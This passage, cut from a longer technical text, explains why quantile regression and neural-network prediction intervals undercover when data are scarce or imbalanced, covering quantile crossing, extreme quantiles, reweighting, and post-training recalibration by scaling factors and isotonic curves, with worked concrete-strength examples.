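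The distribution function is concave in the upper tail, meaning it rises more and more slowly, so the average of its values at two points is below its value halfway between them. The lower tail is the mirror image. Errors of 2.5 megapascals are realistic here, since with d/n = 0.1 the error in the fitted 0.9 quantile has a theoretical standard deviation of about 2.7 megapascals.

The proof by Bai and colleagues extends this argument to the whole range of errors. Let F be the distribution function of the noise, f its density and z its true τ-quantile. If the inputs are independent standard normal variables, the errors in the d coefficients shift the prediction at a random input by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and some variance r². If the intercept is also off by an amount b, expanding F around z gives

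$$\text{coverage} \approx \tau + f(z)\,b + \tfrac{1}{2} f'(z)\, r^2, \qquad r^2 \approx \frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{f(z)^2}\cdot\frac{d}{n}$$

In the upper tail of a single-peaked distribution the density is falling, so f′(z) is negative and the coefficient errors always reduce coverage. The intercept can push coverage either way, because its error depends on the noise:

$$b \approx -\,\frac{\tau(1-\tau)f'(z) + (2\tau-1)f(z)^2}{2f(z)^3}\cdot\frac{d}{n}$$

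The table evaluates both effects, in percentage points of coverage, for τ = 0.9 and d/n = 0.1.

| Noise distribution | Coefficient errors | Intercept error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −3.3 | −0.7 | −4.0 |
| Logistic | −4.0 | 0.0 | −4.0 |
| Student's t, three degrees of freedom | −5.1 | +1.1 | −4.0 |

The two effects add up to the same total, −(τ − ½)d/n, in every row because their f′(z) terms cancel.

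### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem assumes that the true relationship is linear, the inputs are normally distributed (they may be correlated), the noise has the same smooth distribution at every input, and the model is fit without penalties. The result is exact only in a limit where n and d grow together at a fixed, small ratio. Older theory kept d fixed while n grew, and in that limit the shortfall vanishes.

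A second theorem in the paper relaxes some of these conditions but adds others. The noise level may vary with the input, and the inputs need only have a symmetric distribution with light tails. However, the noise must have a symmetric, single-peaked density, τ must exceed ¾, and the intercept must be known. Any estimate of the coefficients that is close to the truth but not exact then undercovers by at least a constant times its squared error. This holds for any estimation method, so replacing the pinball loss would not avoid the problem.

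Bai and colleagues checked the main theorem on simulated data with 100 inputs and between 200 and 5,000 cases. Coverage closely matched their full theory, which requires solving a system of equations numerically. The simple formula was accurate at almost every ratio of inputs to cases for τ = 0.8, but only at small ratios for τ = 0.9 and 0.95. *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2025) reports a miss rate more than twice the target in a simulation with 300 cases and 90 inputs.

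Real data fit the formula less well. Bai and colleagues trained on subsets of a medical expenditure survey with 139 inputs. With five training cases per input, a linear model of the 0.9 quantile covered 87.2% of test outcomes, while the formula gives 82%. When they replaced the outcomes with artificial ones from a linear model with normal noise, coverage was 87.0%. A nonlinear relationship therefore cannot explain why coverage was higher than the formula gives. Inputs that are far from normally distributed, or training that stopped before reaching the exact minimum, could explain it.

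### When the model can fit every training case

If d is well above n, a linear model can pass through every training outcome. The pinball loss is then zero, its minimum, for any τ. Bai and colleagues prove that gradient descent starting from zero, with suitably shrinking steps, converges to the exact fit with the smallest coefficients. If the inputs are normal and the noise is symmetric around zero, this fit lies above about half of new outcomes. One-sided coverage is therefore close to 50% whether τ is 0.6 or 0.99, and it gets closer as d grows.

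For a prediction interval the consequence is worse, because the lower and upper quantiles become the same function:

1. Each training step changes the coefficients by a weighted sum of the training inputs. Starting from zero, the coefficients therefore always remain a weighted sum of those inputs.
2. Only one such sum passes through all the training outcomes, provided the training inputs are linearly independent.
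3. The level τ changes the path that training follows but not this end point, so training at τ = 0.05 and at τ = 0.95 produces identical coefficients.

The interval between the two quantiles has zero width at every input and contains essentially no new outcomes.

A Gaussian interval collapses similarly when its variance shrinks to zero, but an interval trained with the pinball loss collapses more slowly. At τ = 0.95, the loss is 19 times steeper for outcomes above the output than for those below, so the upper output rises quickly towards higher outcomes and falls slowly towards lower ones. If training stops early, the interval can still have a useful width.

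The proof does not apply to neural networks, because many different network functions can fit the same training outcomes. If a network fits every training case exactly at both quantile levels, its two predicted quantiles are equal at the training inputs but can differ between those inputs.

### Coverage of trained networks on real data

Bai and colleagues also fitted the 0.9 quantile on six real datasets: crime rates in communities, bicycle rentals, school achievement in Tennessee (Star) and three rounds of the medical expenditure survey (MEPS). They compared a linear model with two networks that each had two hidden layers, one with 64 units per layer and the other with 512. In a fourth model, also with 512 units per layer, they trained only the output layer and left the hidden layers at their random starting values. They trained each model for 1,500 passes through 80% of the data. The table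 gives average coverage on the other 20% over eight random seeds, each with its own split, starting weights and order of training cases.

| Dataset | Training cases | Inputs | Linear | Width 64 | Width 512 | Width 512, output layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community | 1,599 | 100 | 88.6% | 76.5% | 63.1% | 87.9% |
| Bike | 8,708 | 18 | 89.6% | 88.8% | 87.7% | 89.3% |
| Star | 1,728 | 39 | 89.5% | 83.1% | 69.7% | 88.1% |
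| MEPS 19 | 12,628 | 139 | 90.1% | 85.5% | 78.6% | 89.0% |
| MEPS 20 | 14,032 | 139 | 90.1% | 86.5% | 80.8% | 89.6% |
| MEPS 21 | 12,524 | 139 | 90.0% | 83.8% | 73.1% | 89.2% |

On every dataset, the fully trained network with 512 units per layer covered less than the one with 64, and both covered less than the linear model. On Community, the differences are far larger than the standard deviation between seeds, which was at most 2.9 points. The narrower network has 10,689 parameters and the wider one has 314,881, for 1,599 training cases.

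The linear formula does not reliably predict a network's coverage from its parameter count. Training only the output layer adjusts 512 weights and an intercept. With that many parameters, the formula would give 77% coverage on Community, but measured coverage was 87.9%. The narrower network has more parameters than training cases, yet it covered 76.5%, well above 50%.

A large dataset did not prevent undercoverage either. The wider network covered only 73.1% on MEPS 21, even with 12,524 training cases. The experiments do not vary the number of cases within each dataset, so they do not show how quickly a network's coverage recovers as data are added.

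The table also understates the problem for a two-sided interval, because it counts only outcomes above the upper quantile as misses. Bai and colleagues repeated the experiment at τ = 0.95, the upper end of a 90% interval. On Community, the estimated quantile covered 86.2% of outcomes at network width 64 and 74.4% at width 512. If as many outcomes fell below the lower quantile as above the upper one, the full intervals would cover about 72% and 49%.

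Quantile networks can do much better with careful tuning. In *Relaxed Quantile Regression*, Pouplin, Jeffares and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer networks with 64 hidden units on 12 benchmark datasets. Their ordinary quantile regression came within 2.5 points of the 90% target on all 12. They trained on 60% of each dataset and used another 20% to choose the dropout rate, the learning rate and the stopping point. They chose the stopping point with the shortest intervals among those that reached the target coverage on that 20%. This step used held-out data to correct the coverage, so the result does not show that the pinball loss achieves it alone.

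### Raising the level to compensate

For a linear model, the formula suggests a simple correction, which is to train at a higher level than the one required. Setting the coverage at an adjusted level equal to the target gives

$$\tau_{\text{adj}} - \left(\tau_{\text{adj}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\frac{d}{n} = \tau \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \tau_{\text{adj}} = \frac{\tau - \dfrac{d}{2n}}{1 - \dfrac{d}{n}}$$

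With τ = 0.9 and d/n = 0.1, the adjusted level is 0.85/0.9 ≈ 0.944. Putting 0.944 back into the coverage formula returns 90%.

Gibbs and colleagues attribute a correction of this kind to Bai and colleagues, but print it with 1 − d/2n in the denominator. That version gives 0.895 in the same example. It is probably a misprint, because it would lower the level and reduce coverage further.

The correction stops working when data are too scarce. The adjusted level reaches its maximum of 1 when d/n equals 2(1 − τ). For the upper end of a 90% interval, this happens at d/n = 0.1, so ten cases per input are too few. With 20 cases per input, the correction changes the levels from 0.05 and 0.95 to about 0.026 and 0.974.

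A neural network has no single number to use as d, so its correction has to come from data. Conformalized quantile regression, for example, moves both ends of the interval by an amount computed from held-out cases.

### Quantile crossing

The true 0.95 quantile can never be below the true 0.05 quantile, but fitted quantiles can cross, an error called quantile crossing. For one concrete mix, a network might put the lower quantile at 38 megapascals and the upper one at 37. No outcome can be both above 38 and below 37, so the interval is empty. *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (2025) points out that crossed quantiles imply a distribution function that falls where it should rise, which amounts to a negative probability density.

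Two separately fitted quantiles can cross when their errors are large relative to the true gap between them. For a linear model with normal noise and d/n = 0.1, the true 0.90 and 0.95 quantiles are 0.36 noise standard deviations apart. Under the usual large-sample theory, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 0.49, so these two quantiles would cross at roughly 23% of inputs. The two ends of a 90% interval are 3.29 noise standard deviations apart, and the estimated gap between them has a standard error of about 0.92, so they would cross at fewer than one input in 1,000.

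More data makes crossing rarer. For linear models of panel data, *Soft-Noncrossing Bayesian Panel Quantile Regression for Measuring Climate Tail Risk* (2026) proves that the probability of crossing goes to zero as the variance of the estimates shrinks, provided the true quantiles are a fixed distance apart. Crossing becomes more likely when a flexible network is trained on few cases, because both of its predicted quantiles approach the same training outcomes and a small error is enough to reverse their order.

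Building the correct order into the network can prevent quantile curves from crossing. On simulated data, *Deep Distributional Learning with Non-crossing Quantile Network* (2025) shows crossed curves from an unconstrained network and none from a constrained one. Pouplin and colleagues instead use a loss that treats the two outputs alike, and take the smaller one as the lower end of the interval.

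However, sorting crossed quantiles does not ensure that the interval is wide enough. For the concrete mix, sorting gives an interval from 37 to 38 megapascals. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 megapascals, this interval covers at most 8% of outcomes.

### Why extreme quantiles need more data

Higher nominal levels require quantiles further into the tails, where there are fewer cases to estimate them from. In the formula for r², the variance of a fitted quantile is proportional to τ(1 − τ)/f(z)², and the density f(z) falls quickly in the tail. For normal noise, the variance at τ = 0.95 is 2.8 times the variance at the median, and at τ = 0.995 it is 15 times as large. Estimating the ends of a 99% interval as precisely as those of a 90% interval therefore takes more than five times as many cases.

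*Extremal Quantile Regression* (2016) measures the data available for estimating a quantile by τn/d if the quantile is low and (1 − τ)n/d if it is high. This would be the expected number of cases beyond the quantile in each group if the inputs were indicators that divided the data into d equal groups. Simulations with continuous inputs suggest that the usual normal approximation for the estimated coefficients works once the measure reaches about 15 to 20. The estimates can be very inaccurate when the measure is below 1.

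Small datasets often fall far short of this. The Community data have 1,599 training cases and 100 inputs, so the measure for either end of a 90% interval is 0.05 × 1,599/100 ≈ 0.8. With 20 inputs, a 90% interval would need 6,000 cases to reach 15, and a 99% interval would need 60,000.

An alternative is to estimate a less extreme quantile and extrapolate with a model of the tail. *Extremal Quantile Regression* compares this with direct regression on 1,738 daily returns of Citigroup shares, using seven coefficients. At τ = 0.005, only about 1.2 returns per coefficient fall below the quantile. Direct regression gave the previous day's fall in the share price a coefficient of −2.2, while extrapolation from the 0.05 quantile gave −4.8. Extrapolation uses more of the data, but its accuracy depends on the tail model, much as the accuracy of a Gaussian interval depends on normal errors.

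Judging by the number of inputs can also overstate how much data there is. If an indicator equals one for only 2% of cases, its coefficient behaves like a quantile estimated from that 2% alone. If 20 of 1,000 concrete mixes are of a rare type, we would expect only about one of those 20 to lie above the type's true 0.95 quantile.

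## What imbalanced data add to the problem

Training a model on too few cases for its flexibility can reduce coverage anywhere in a dataset. Imbalance concentrates the shortfall where cases are fewest, and a check of overall coverage is least likely to detect it there.

### How common cases dominate the loss

Training minimises a loss averaged over all cases, so each part of the data counts in proportion to its share. Kowatsch, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Imbalance in Regression Datasets*, write the expected loss as

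$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}] = \int \hat{\mathcal{L}}(y)\, p(y)\, dy$$

where p(y) is the density of the target values and L̂(y) is the average loss among cases with target y. If every part starts with the same average loss, halving it for 5% of the cases lowers the total by only 2.5%. A 2.6% improvement on the other cases would do as much.

This would not matter if the network could fit every group perfectly, but weight penalties, early stopping and limited size make the groups compete. Suppose high-strength concrete is on average 30 megapascals stronger than ordinary concrete, and the model represents this difference by a single coefficient d with a penalty λd². If the high-strength mixes have a share π and the prediction for ordinary mixes is already right, the part of the squared-error loss that depends on d, and its minimum, are

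$$\pi\,(30-d)^2 + \lambda d^2, \qquad d = \frac{30\,\pi}{\pi+\lambda}$$

With λ = 0.03 and two equally large groups, d is 28.3, so predictions for high-strength mixes are 1.7 megapascals too low. If high-strength mixes make up only 5% of the data, d is 18.75 and the predictions are 11.25 megapascals too low. Adding more ordinary mixes at the same λ makes this error larger, even though the high-strength data stay the same.

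Kowatsch and colleagues trained a regression network on targets clustered around 0 and 1. They kept the number of cases near 1 fixed and added cases near 0. When the clusters were the same size, the mean absolute error was 0.10 overall and 0.09 in the cluster near 1. With 20 times as many cases near 0, the overall error fell to 0.05, while the error in the rare cluster rose to 0.90, almost as bad as always predicting 0. Predictions should lean somewhat towards the common cluster when an input could belong to either, but a classifier trained on the same task still recognised 57% of the rare cases at that ratio, so the inputs contained information that the regression network had not used.

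In *Delving into Deep Imbalanced Regression*, Yang, Zha and colleagues (2021) found signs of the same pull inside a network that estimates age from photographs. The network's average internal features for ages 0 to 6, which had few images, closely resembled those for age 30, near the age with the most images. The features for age 30 were more similar to those for age 1 than to those for age 17. If a network computed its interval widths from such features, it would tend to give small children the widths it had learned from adults.

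### A borrowed width and the average that hides it

Suppose the noise in the concrete example has a standard deviation of 5 megapascals in both groups, and the network gives every mix an interval of the same width. Suppose also that its predictions are right on average for the 95% of mixes that are ordinary, but average 11.25 megapascals too low for the 5% that are high-strength. An interval that extends 9.06 megapascals on either side of the prediction then covers 93% of the ordinary mixes and 33% of the high-strength ones, so total coverage is still 90%.

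Fitting a single variance to all the errors with the Gaussian NLL would give nearly the same interval, 9.2 megapascals either side of the prediction. With the same predictions, the interval would have to extend 17.7 megapascals either side to cover 90% of the high-strength mixes.

Total coverage can hide poor coverage in a group, especially a small one. If total coverage is at least 1 − α, a group with share π of the cases can fall short of the nominal level by at most α(1 − π)/π, because coverage of the other cases cannot exceed 100%. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) uses this bound in a study of predictions for Alzheimer's disease. At a nominal level of 90%, a group with half the cases must have at least 80% coverage and one with a fifth must have at least 50%, but a group with a tenth or fewer could have no coverage.

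Dubey, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates*, measured such a failure in particle physics. Their networks approximate scattering amplitudes, which determine how likely a given particle collision is. Physicists can compute these amplitudes exactly but slowly, so when no noise is added, all of the error comes from the network. The team trained a Gaussian network and a quantile network on about 200,000 simulated collisions that produce a Z boson and a gluon, few of them at high energies, and then measured coverage on 600,000 new ones.

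The Gaussian network's nominal 68% intervals covered too many cases overall. They covered nearly 100% of cases at low energies, where data were plentiful, but less than 50% in parts of the high-energy tail. The quantile network's coverage was close to the nominal 68% at low energies, but it fluctuated in the tail and eventually fell almost to zero. For collisions with two gluons, coverage at high energies was between 50% and 60% for the Gaussian network and below 20% for the quantile network.

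Dubey and colleagues attribute the failure in the tail to a lack of training data, but the amplitudes there may also be harder to approximate, and the experiment does not separate the two causes. When they added 5% Gaussian noise to the training amplitudes, the shortfall at higher energies was only about five percentage points, probably because the noise was large enough to make the network's own errors matter less.

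Imbalance can also lead to wide intervals around poor predictions. A network trained with the Gaussian NLL can give a large variance to cases it predicts badly, which slows the correction of their means. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Homoscedasticity*, argue that this affects rare cases most, because they tend to have the largest errors and so get the weakest learning signal.

### Experiments on rare target values

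Yang and colleagues coined the term "deep imbalanced regression" for training a network on unevenly distributed continuous targets to perform well across the whole range. Their largest benchmark has 191,500 training photographs, with between 1 and 7,149 for each year of age. An ordinary network had a mean absolute error of 7.2 years for ages with more than 100 training photographs and 26.3 years for ages with fewer than 20.

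The number of images at a single age predicts the error at that age poorly, because images of neighbouring ages also provide information. Yang and colleagues therefore smooth the counts across nearby ages, a method they call label distribution smoothing. On a subset of the data made for this comparison, smoothing strengthened the correlation between count and error from −0.47 to −0.83. In the full benchmark, weighting the loss by the inverse square root of the smoothed counts reduced the error for the rarest ages from 26.3 to 22.5 years and raised the error for common ages slightly, from 7.2 to 7.3 years.

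More recent results on sensor data are less consistent. Puetz, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Blind Spots in Deep Imbalanced Regression Evaluation*, trained networks on nine tasks, including heart rate and air pollution, with ten random seeds each. For fine particles (PM2.5), the ordinary average error was 38, but the average was 185 when equally wide ranges of target values had equal weight. Across the nine tasks, four of the six correction methods tested reduced this balanced error and two increased it.

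Errors also tended to vary more between seeds in target ranges with fewer cases (the rank correlation between the number of cases and the spread of the error was between −0.57 and −0.95). This spread is part of the uncertainty about the model, which the variance from a single network omits. Intervals therefore probably need the most extra width for rare cases, although Puetz and colleagues measured only the errors of point predictions.

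### Rare inputs and rare outcomes

A rare case can be a rare input or a rare outcome, and low coverage means something different for each. An engineer can recognise a rare input, such as an unusual concrete recipe, before testing. A rare outcome, such as an unusually strong sample, may come from an ordinary recipe and becomes known only after the test.

Suppose the outcome is standard normal noise that no input helps to predict. The exact 90% interval, from −1.645 to 1.645, is correct for every input but covers none of the most extreme 10% of outcomes. An interval centred on zero would have to reach ±2.58 to cover 90% of those extreme outcomes, and it would then cover 99% of all outcomes. So low coverage among extreme outcomes does not prove that a model is bad. *On the relationship between prediction intervals, tests of sharp nulls and inference* (2025) gives a similar example for treatment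 effects, in which a valid 95% interval covers with probability one or zero once the size of the effect is fixed.

The inputs usually explain part of the variation. Suppose the average strengths of different recipes are normally distributed with a mean of 40 megapascals and a standard deviation of 8.7, and batches of one recipe vary normally with a standard deviation of 5. The standard deviation across all batches is then 10. Exact 90% intervals extend 8.2 megapascals either side of the recipe's average and cover 90% of the batches of every recipe. But they cover only 77% of the batches that measure 60 megapascals, and 57% of those that measure 70. A batch that measures 70 comes, on average, from a recipe with a mean of 62.5, and the other 7.5 is due to chance.

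Coverage given the input and coverage given the outcome are therefore different demands:

$$P\big(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\big) \ge 1-\alpha \qquad \text{and} \qquad P\big(Y \in C(X) \mid Y = y\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

An engineer who wants to predict the strength of concrete from its recipe needs intervals with the right coverage for that recipe. Someone who wants to avoid missing severe outcomes needs the right coverage among those outcomes. Randahl, Williams and Hegre (2024), in *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict*, want this second kind of coverage for forecasts of war deaths, where most values are near zero but the months with many deaths matter most. They note that standard conformal intervals tend to cover too many of the common values and too few of the rare ones. Randahl, Hjort and Williams (2026), in *pintervals*, describe the same pattern as a general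 property of these methods. The example of concrete strength shows that this pattern can occur even when every interval has exactly the right coverage for its input.

Judging models only on extreme outcomes can also favour the worse one. In *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared the best possible forecast with one that was always 2.5 units higher. Across all outcomes, the best forecast had a mean absolute error of 0.64 and the biased forecast 2.51. Among outcomes above 1.64, however, the biased forecast had the smaller error, 1.16 against 1.35. Lerch and colleagues therefore advise against grouping cases by outcome, and *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping them by prediction.

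This advice conflicts with the usual practice in deep imbalanced regression of reporting errors by ranges of the true target. The conflict matters less when the inputs nearly determine the outcome, because rare outcomes then come almost entirely from recognisable inputs. When outcomes are noisier, some of the error in the rare ranges is unavoidable. Some of the strongest flares missed by the solar flare intervals discussed earlier may have been unavoidable too, since that check also grouped cases by target value.

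### What weighting and oversampling change

The usual remedies are to give rare cases more weight in the loss or to repeat them in the training data, which has the same effect on the average loss. Either can improve the predictions. In the example with the penalised coefficient, weighting the two groups equally would reduce the error for high-strength mixes from 11.25 to 1.7 megapascals.

However, the learned variances and quantiles then describe the reweighted data. Suppose the predicted means are right, the noise has a standard deviation of 5 megapascals for the ordinary 95% of mixes and 10 for the high-strength 5%, and the network again uses one variance for both. The Gaussian NLL gives these 90% intervals:

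| Training | Distance either side (megapascals) | Ordinary mixes covered | High-strength mixes covered | All mixes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 8.8 | 92% | 62% | 91% |
| Groups weighted equally | 13.0 | 99% | 81% | 98% |

The weighted interval has 90% coverage in a population where half the mixes are high-strength, but 98% in the real population. Weighting has a similar effect under the pinball loss, increasing the distance on either side from 8.6 to 13.1 megapascals. If the network could output a separate width for each group, weighting the groups equally would not change the best width for either, because all outcomes at a given input would have the same weight.

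Weights that depend on the target, by contrast, change the distribution of outcomes at each input. If w(y) is the weight, the network learns a density proportional to w(y)p(y | x). In the example with many recipes, weighting each batch in inverse proportion to how common its strength is would move every prediction a third further from 40 megapascals. For a recipe that averages 60 megapascals, the network would predict 66.7, and the predicted standard deviation would rise from 5 to 5.8. The table gives the coverage of the resulting 90% intervals, assuming unlimited data and perfect training.

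| Strength (megapascals) | Unweighted: recipes with this average | Unweighted: batches with this measured strength | Weighted: recipes with this average | Weighted: batches with this measured strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90% | 94% | 94% | 90% |
| 50 | 90% | 90% | 89% | 90% |
| 60 | 90% | 77% | 71% | 90% |
| 70 | 90% | 57% | 46% | 90% |

After weighting, the intervals in the example have correct coverage given the outcome but no longer given the input. This exchange is exact only because all the distributions in the example are normal. Total coverage is 90% with or without weighting, so checking it would not reveal the change.

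In a small dataset, weighting also makes the estimates less stable. With 950 ordinary mixes at weight 1 and 50 high-strength ones at weight 19, a weighted average is only as precise as an ordinary average of

$$\frac{(\sum w_i)^2}{\sum w_i^2} = \frac{1900^2}{19000} = 190$$

cases with the same noise. Repeating the 50 rare mixes 19 times adds no new outcomes, and a flexible network can fit their noise and shrink their variances.

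Some oversampling methods create new cases instead. SMOTER, for example, interpolates between the inputs and targets of existing rare cases. In tests by Yang and colleagues on a smaller set of face images, SMOTER reduced the error for the rarest ages from 13.7 to 12.3 years but increased it for common ages from 6.6 to 7.4 years.

Interpolation also averages out some of the noise. If a new target lies a random fraction of the way between two others with independent noise, its noise variance is on average two thirds of theirs. If a network learned its variance only from interpolated targets, its 90% intervals would cover about 82% of real targets, even if its predicted means were perfect.

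Weighting only the loss for the mean can limit these distortions. Zhou and colleagues' method, DUO, gives extra weight in that loss to rare targets and to cases with a large predicted standard deviation. A separate, unweighted loss fits the variance to the squared residuals while treating the mean as fixed. On the smaller set of face images, DUO reduced the error for the rarest ages from 13.4 to 9.9 years but increased it for common ages from 6.7 to 7.0.

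Zhou and colleagues compare prediction errors, not coverage, but the recipe example illustrates the effect on intervals. For the recipe that averages 60 megapascals, a variance fitted without weights would include the squared error of the exaggerated prediction of 66.7 megapascals. The interval would then extend 13.7 megapascals on either side and cover 92% of batches, instead of 71% with a weighted variance. The unweighted prediction needs only 8.2 megapascals on either side for 90% coverage.

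## Rescaling and recalibrating the predicted uncertainty

The simplest corrections after training don't change the predicted means. One multiplies every predicted standard deviation by the same number, and another adjusts the predicted distribution using a curve. Both use errors on a calibration set, which are as large as errors on new cases. Neither guarantees any particular coverage when the calibration set is finite.

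### One factor for every standard deviation

Suppose a trained Gaussian network has errors eᵢ and predicted standard deviations σᵢ on m calibration cases. If s multiplies every σᵢ, the Gaussian NLL on these cases, without its constant, is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[\ln s + \ln\sigma_i + \frac{e_i^2}{2s^2\sigma_i^2}\right]$$

Its derivative with respect to s is m/s − (1/s³)Σeᵢ²/σᵢ², which is zero when

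$$s^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{e_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

So s² is the average ratio of squared error to predicted variance, which should be one. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, proposed this correction for regression. They modelled it on temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw scores by one constant fitted to held-out data. (The objective printed in their paper has a wrong sign and a wrong factor, but minimising the likelihood loss gives the formula above.)

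Five concrete mixes are enough to work through it:

| Predicted standard deviation (megapascals) | Error (megapascals) | Squared error / predicted variance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −8 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 6 | 1.44 |
| 5 | −2 | 0.16 |
| 7.5 | 9 | 1.44 |
| 7.5 | 3 | 0.16 |

The ratios average 1.44, so s = 1.2. For a mix with a predicted standard deviation of 5 megapascals, the half-width of the 90% interval grows from 8.2 to 9.9 megapascals. But the first mix accounts for more than half of the sum of the ratios. Without it, s² would be 0.80 and the correction would make every interval 11% narrower.

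### How precise the factor is

If the errors are independent and normal, and the predicted variances are wrong only by a common factor, the standard error of the scaling factor s is about s/√(2m), where m is the number of calibration cases. With 20 cases, that is 16% of s. A nominal 90% interval covers about 83% of cases if s is 16% too small and about 94% if it is 16% too large.

Underestimating the scaling factor s lowers coverage more than overestimating it by the same amount raises coverage, so average coverage is slightly low. Under the same assumptions, a new error divided by its corrected standard deviation follows Student's t-distribution with m degrees of freedom. Average coverage is therefore 88.4% with 20 calibration cases and 83.9% with five. Replacing the multiplier 1.645 with the t-distribution's 1.725 would bring the average for 20 cases back to 90%, but any one calibration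 set could still give a value of s that is far off. Heavier-tailed errors make s less stable. If the errors follow a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, the standard error of s with 20 cases roughly doubles, to about 32%.

Levi and colleagues had far more data. Their network located objects in photographs and predicted a standard deviation for each of four box coordinates. They calibrated it on about 6,000 images of road scenes and tested it on 37,000 objects. The fitted scaling factors were between 1.1 and 1.2, so if the errors were normally distributed, the uncorrected 90% intervals would have covered 83% to 87% of the true values. They also grouped the test cases by predicted standard deviation and compared it with the actual error in each group. Rescaling reduced the average relative gap from 13–25%, depending on the coordinate, to 5–8%.

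### A curve for the whole distribution

A single factor stretches the normal distribution but keeps its shape. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, correct the shape as well. Let F(y | x) be the probability that the network gives to outcomes below y. For each calibration case they compute F at the measured outcome, and then count how often it falls at or below each level p:

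$$\hat R(p) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\{F(y_i \mid x_i) \le p\}$$

If only 80 of 100 outcomes lie below the predicted 0.95 quantile, R̂(0.95) is 0.80, and that value becomes the 0.80 quantile. The new 0.95 quantile is the old quantile at whatever level p makes R̂(p) reach 0.95. For a Gaussian network, the corrected quantile at level τ is

$$q_\tau(x) = \mu(x) + c_\tau\,\sigma(x), \qquad c_\tau = \Phi^{-1}\big(\hat R^{-1}(\tau)\big)$$

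where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With a scale factor, c_τ has to be s times the normal quantile. The curve allows any multipliers that rise with τ, so it can give a skewed distribution a longer upper side or make a 99% interval wider without widening the 80% interval.

This freedom makes the curve less precise when data are few. Kuleshov and colleagues recommend isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never decreases. The counts never decrease either, so the curve passes through all of them, and calibration looks perfect on the calibration set whatever the network predicted. With 20 cases, R̂ rises in steps of five percentage points, and every quantile above 0.95 depends on the single largest value of F. The standard error of the coverage at τ = 0.95 is about 4.9 points, compared with 2.7 for a scale factor when the errors are normal, so the curve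 would need more than three times as many cases to be as precise.

Kuleshov and colleagues promise calibrated predictions only "given enough" independent data. They tested the method on eight datasets with 194 to 8,192 cases. The calibration error fell on all eight for a neural network with dropout, but rose on two for Bayesian linear regression. They fitted the recalibration curve on the training set and saw no significant overfitting. This would work less well for a network that fits its training points closely, because its small training errors would give the curve little to correct.

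### A comparison on 57 datasets

Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023), in *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, compared such corrections with penalties added during training. They used 57 tabular datasets with 135 to 50,000 training cases and kept 15% of each dataset for calibration, which is about 31 cases for the smallest. Two of their networks output a mixture of three normal distributions, and a third network output 64 quantiles. They measured calibration by the average gap between each quantile level and the share of test outcomes below that quantile.

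The paper is unclear about how often the uncorrected networks were miscalibrated. It gives a p-value of zero for most datasets, but also reports that the test rejected calibration for only 11 of the 57. Its comparison of the corrections is clearer, with correction after training giving significantly better calibration than a training penalty for all three networks. A penalty uses only the errors on the training cases, which are too small when the network is overfitted. Combining the two approaches did not improve calibration significantly and made the likelihood worse.

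The choice of curve strongly affected the likelihood. A step function gives zero density to any outcome between its steps, so the test loss was infinite. Joining the steps with straight lines raised the loss substantially, and a smooth curve raised it much less. This matters little to someone who needs only a 90% interval. Dheur later built the recalibration step into training, which improved the likelihood while keeping the calibration and is an option for someone who needs the density.

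Dheur and Ben Taieb also tested fitting the correction on the training data instead of a separate calibration set. The network then trained on 80% of the data instead of 65%, and its predicted distributions were narrower. But calibration was worse, and significantly worse for the mixture network with a linear or smooth curve. Corrections fitted on training data still tended to calibrate better than the training penalties.

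They attribute the success of correction after training to its link with conformal calibration. Dividing the count in R̂ by m + 1 instead of m makes the corrected quantile the same as a conformal one, with the same guarantee, which comes from ranking the calibration cases. The curves in the experiments used slightly different formulas, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to them. The results also pool datasets of all sizes, and only 14 of the 57 have fewer than 1,000 training cases, so they provide little evidence about how the methods compare when the calibration set has 20 or 30 cases.

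### Rescaling after the variances collapse

Jordahn and colleagues tested rescaling on four datasets, none of them small:

| Dataset | Prediction tasks | Training cases | Held-out cases | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QM9 (small molecules) | 10 | 110,000 | 10,000 | 10,381 |
| UTKFace (age from photographs) | 1 | 19,284 | 2,410 | 2,412 |
| California house prices | 1 | 13,209 | 3,303 | 4,128 |
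| Year (release year of songs) | 1 | 370,972 | 92,743 | 51,630 |

On the face images, rescaling reduced the average test loss of an ordinary mean-variance network from 27.4 to 3.4. The paper reports coverage only after rescaling, but we can roughly estimate the earlier coverage from the drop in loss. If the average ratio of squared error to predicted variance, s², is the same for the calibration and test cases, rescaling lowers the loss by ½(s² − 1 − ln s²). A drop of 24 then means that the predicted standard deviations were about seven times too small. With normal errors, a nominal 90% interval would have covered about 18% of outcomes. For the house prices, the drop of 0.13 implies a factor of about 1.4 and coverage of about 76%. With heavy-tailed errors, coverage would have been higher in both cases, because a few extreme ratios can dominate s².

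A single scaling factor can repair such a collapse because the networks mostly still gave larger variances to harder cases, although on the wrong scale. Jordahn and colleagues found exceptions for four of the QM9 energies, where the rescaled networks predicted nearly the same uncertainty for every molecule.

Their own method can learn these differences from held-out data. A deep network computes a series of internal features, one layer after another, and the last layer keeps what is useful for predicting the mean. Information about the noise may be missing there, or present in a form that a linear function cannot read. The method therefore freezes the trained network and adds a small linear output, or head, to each of several layers:

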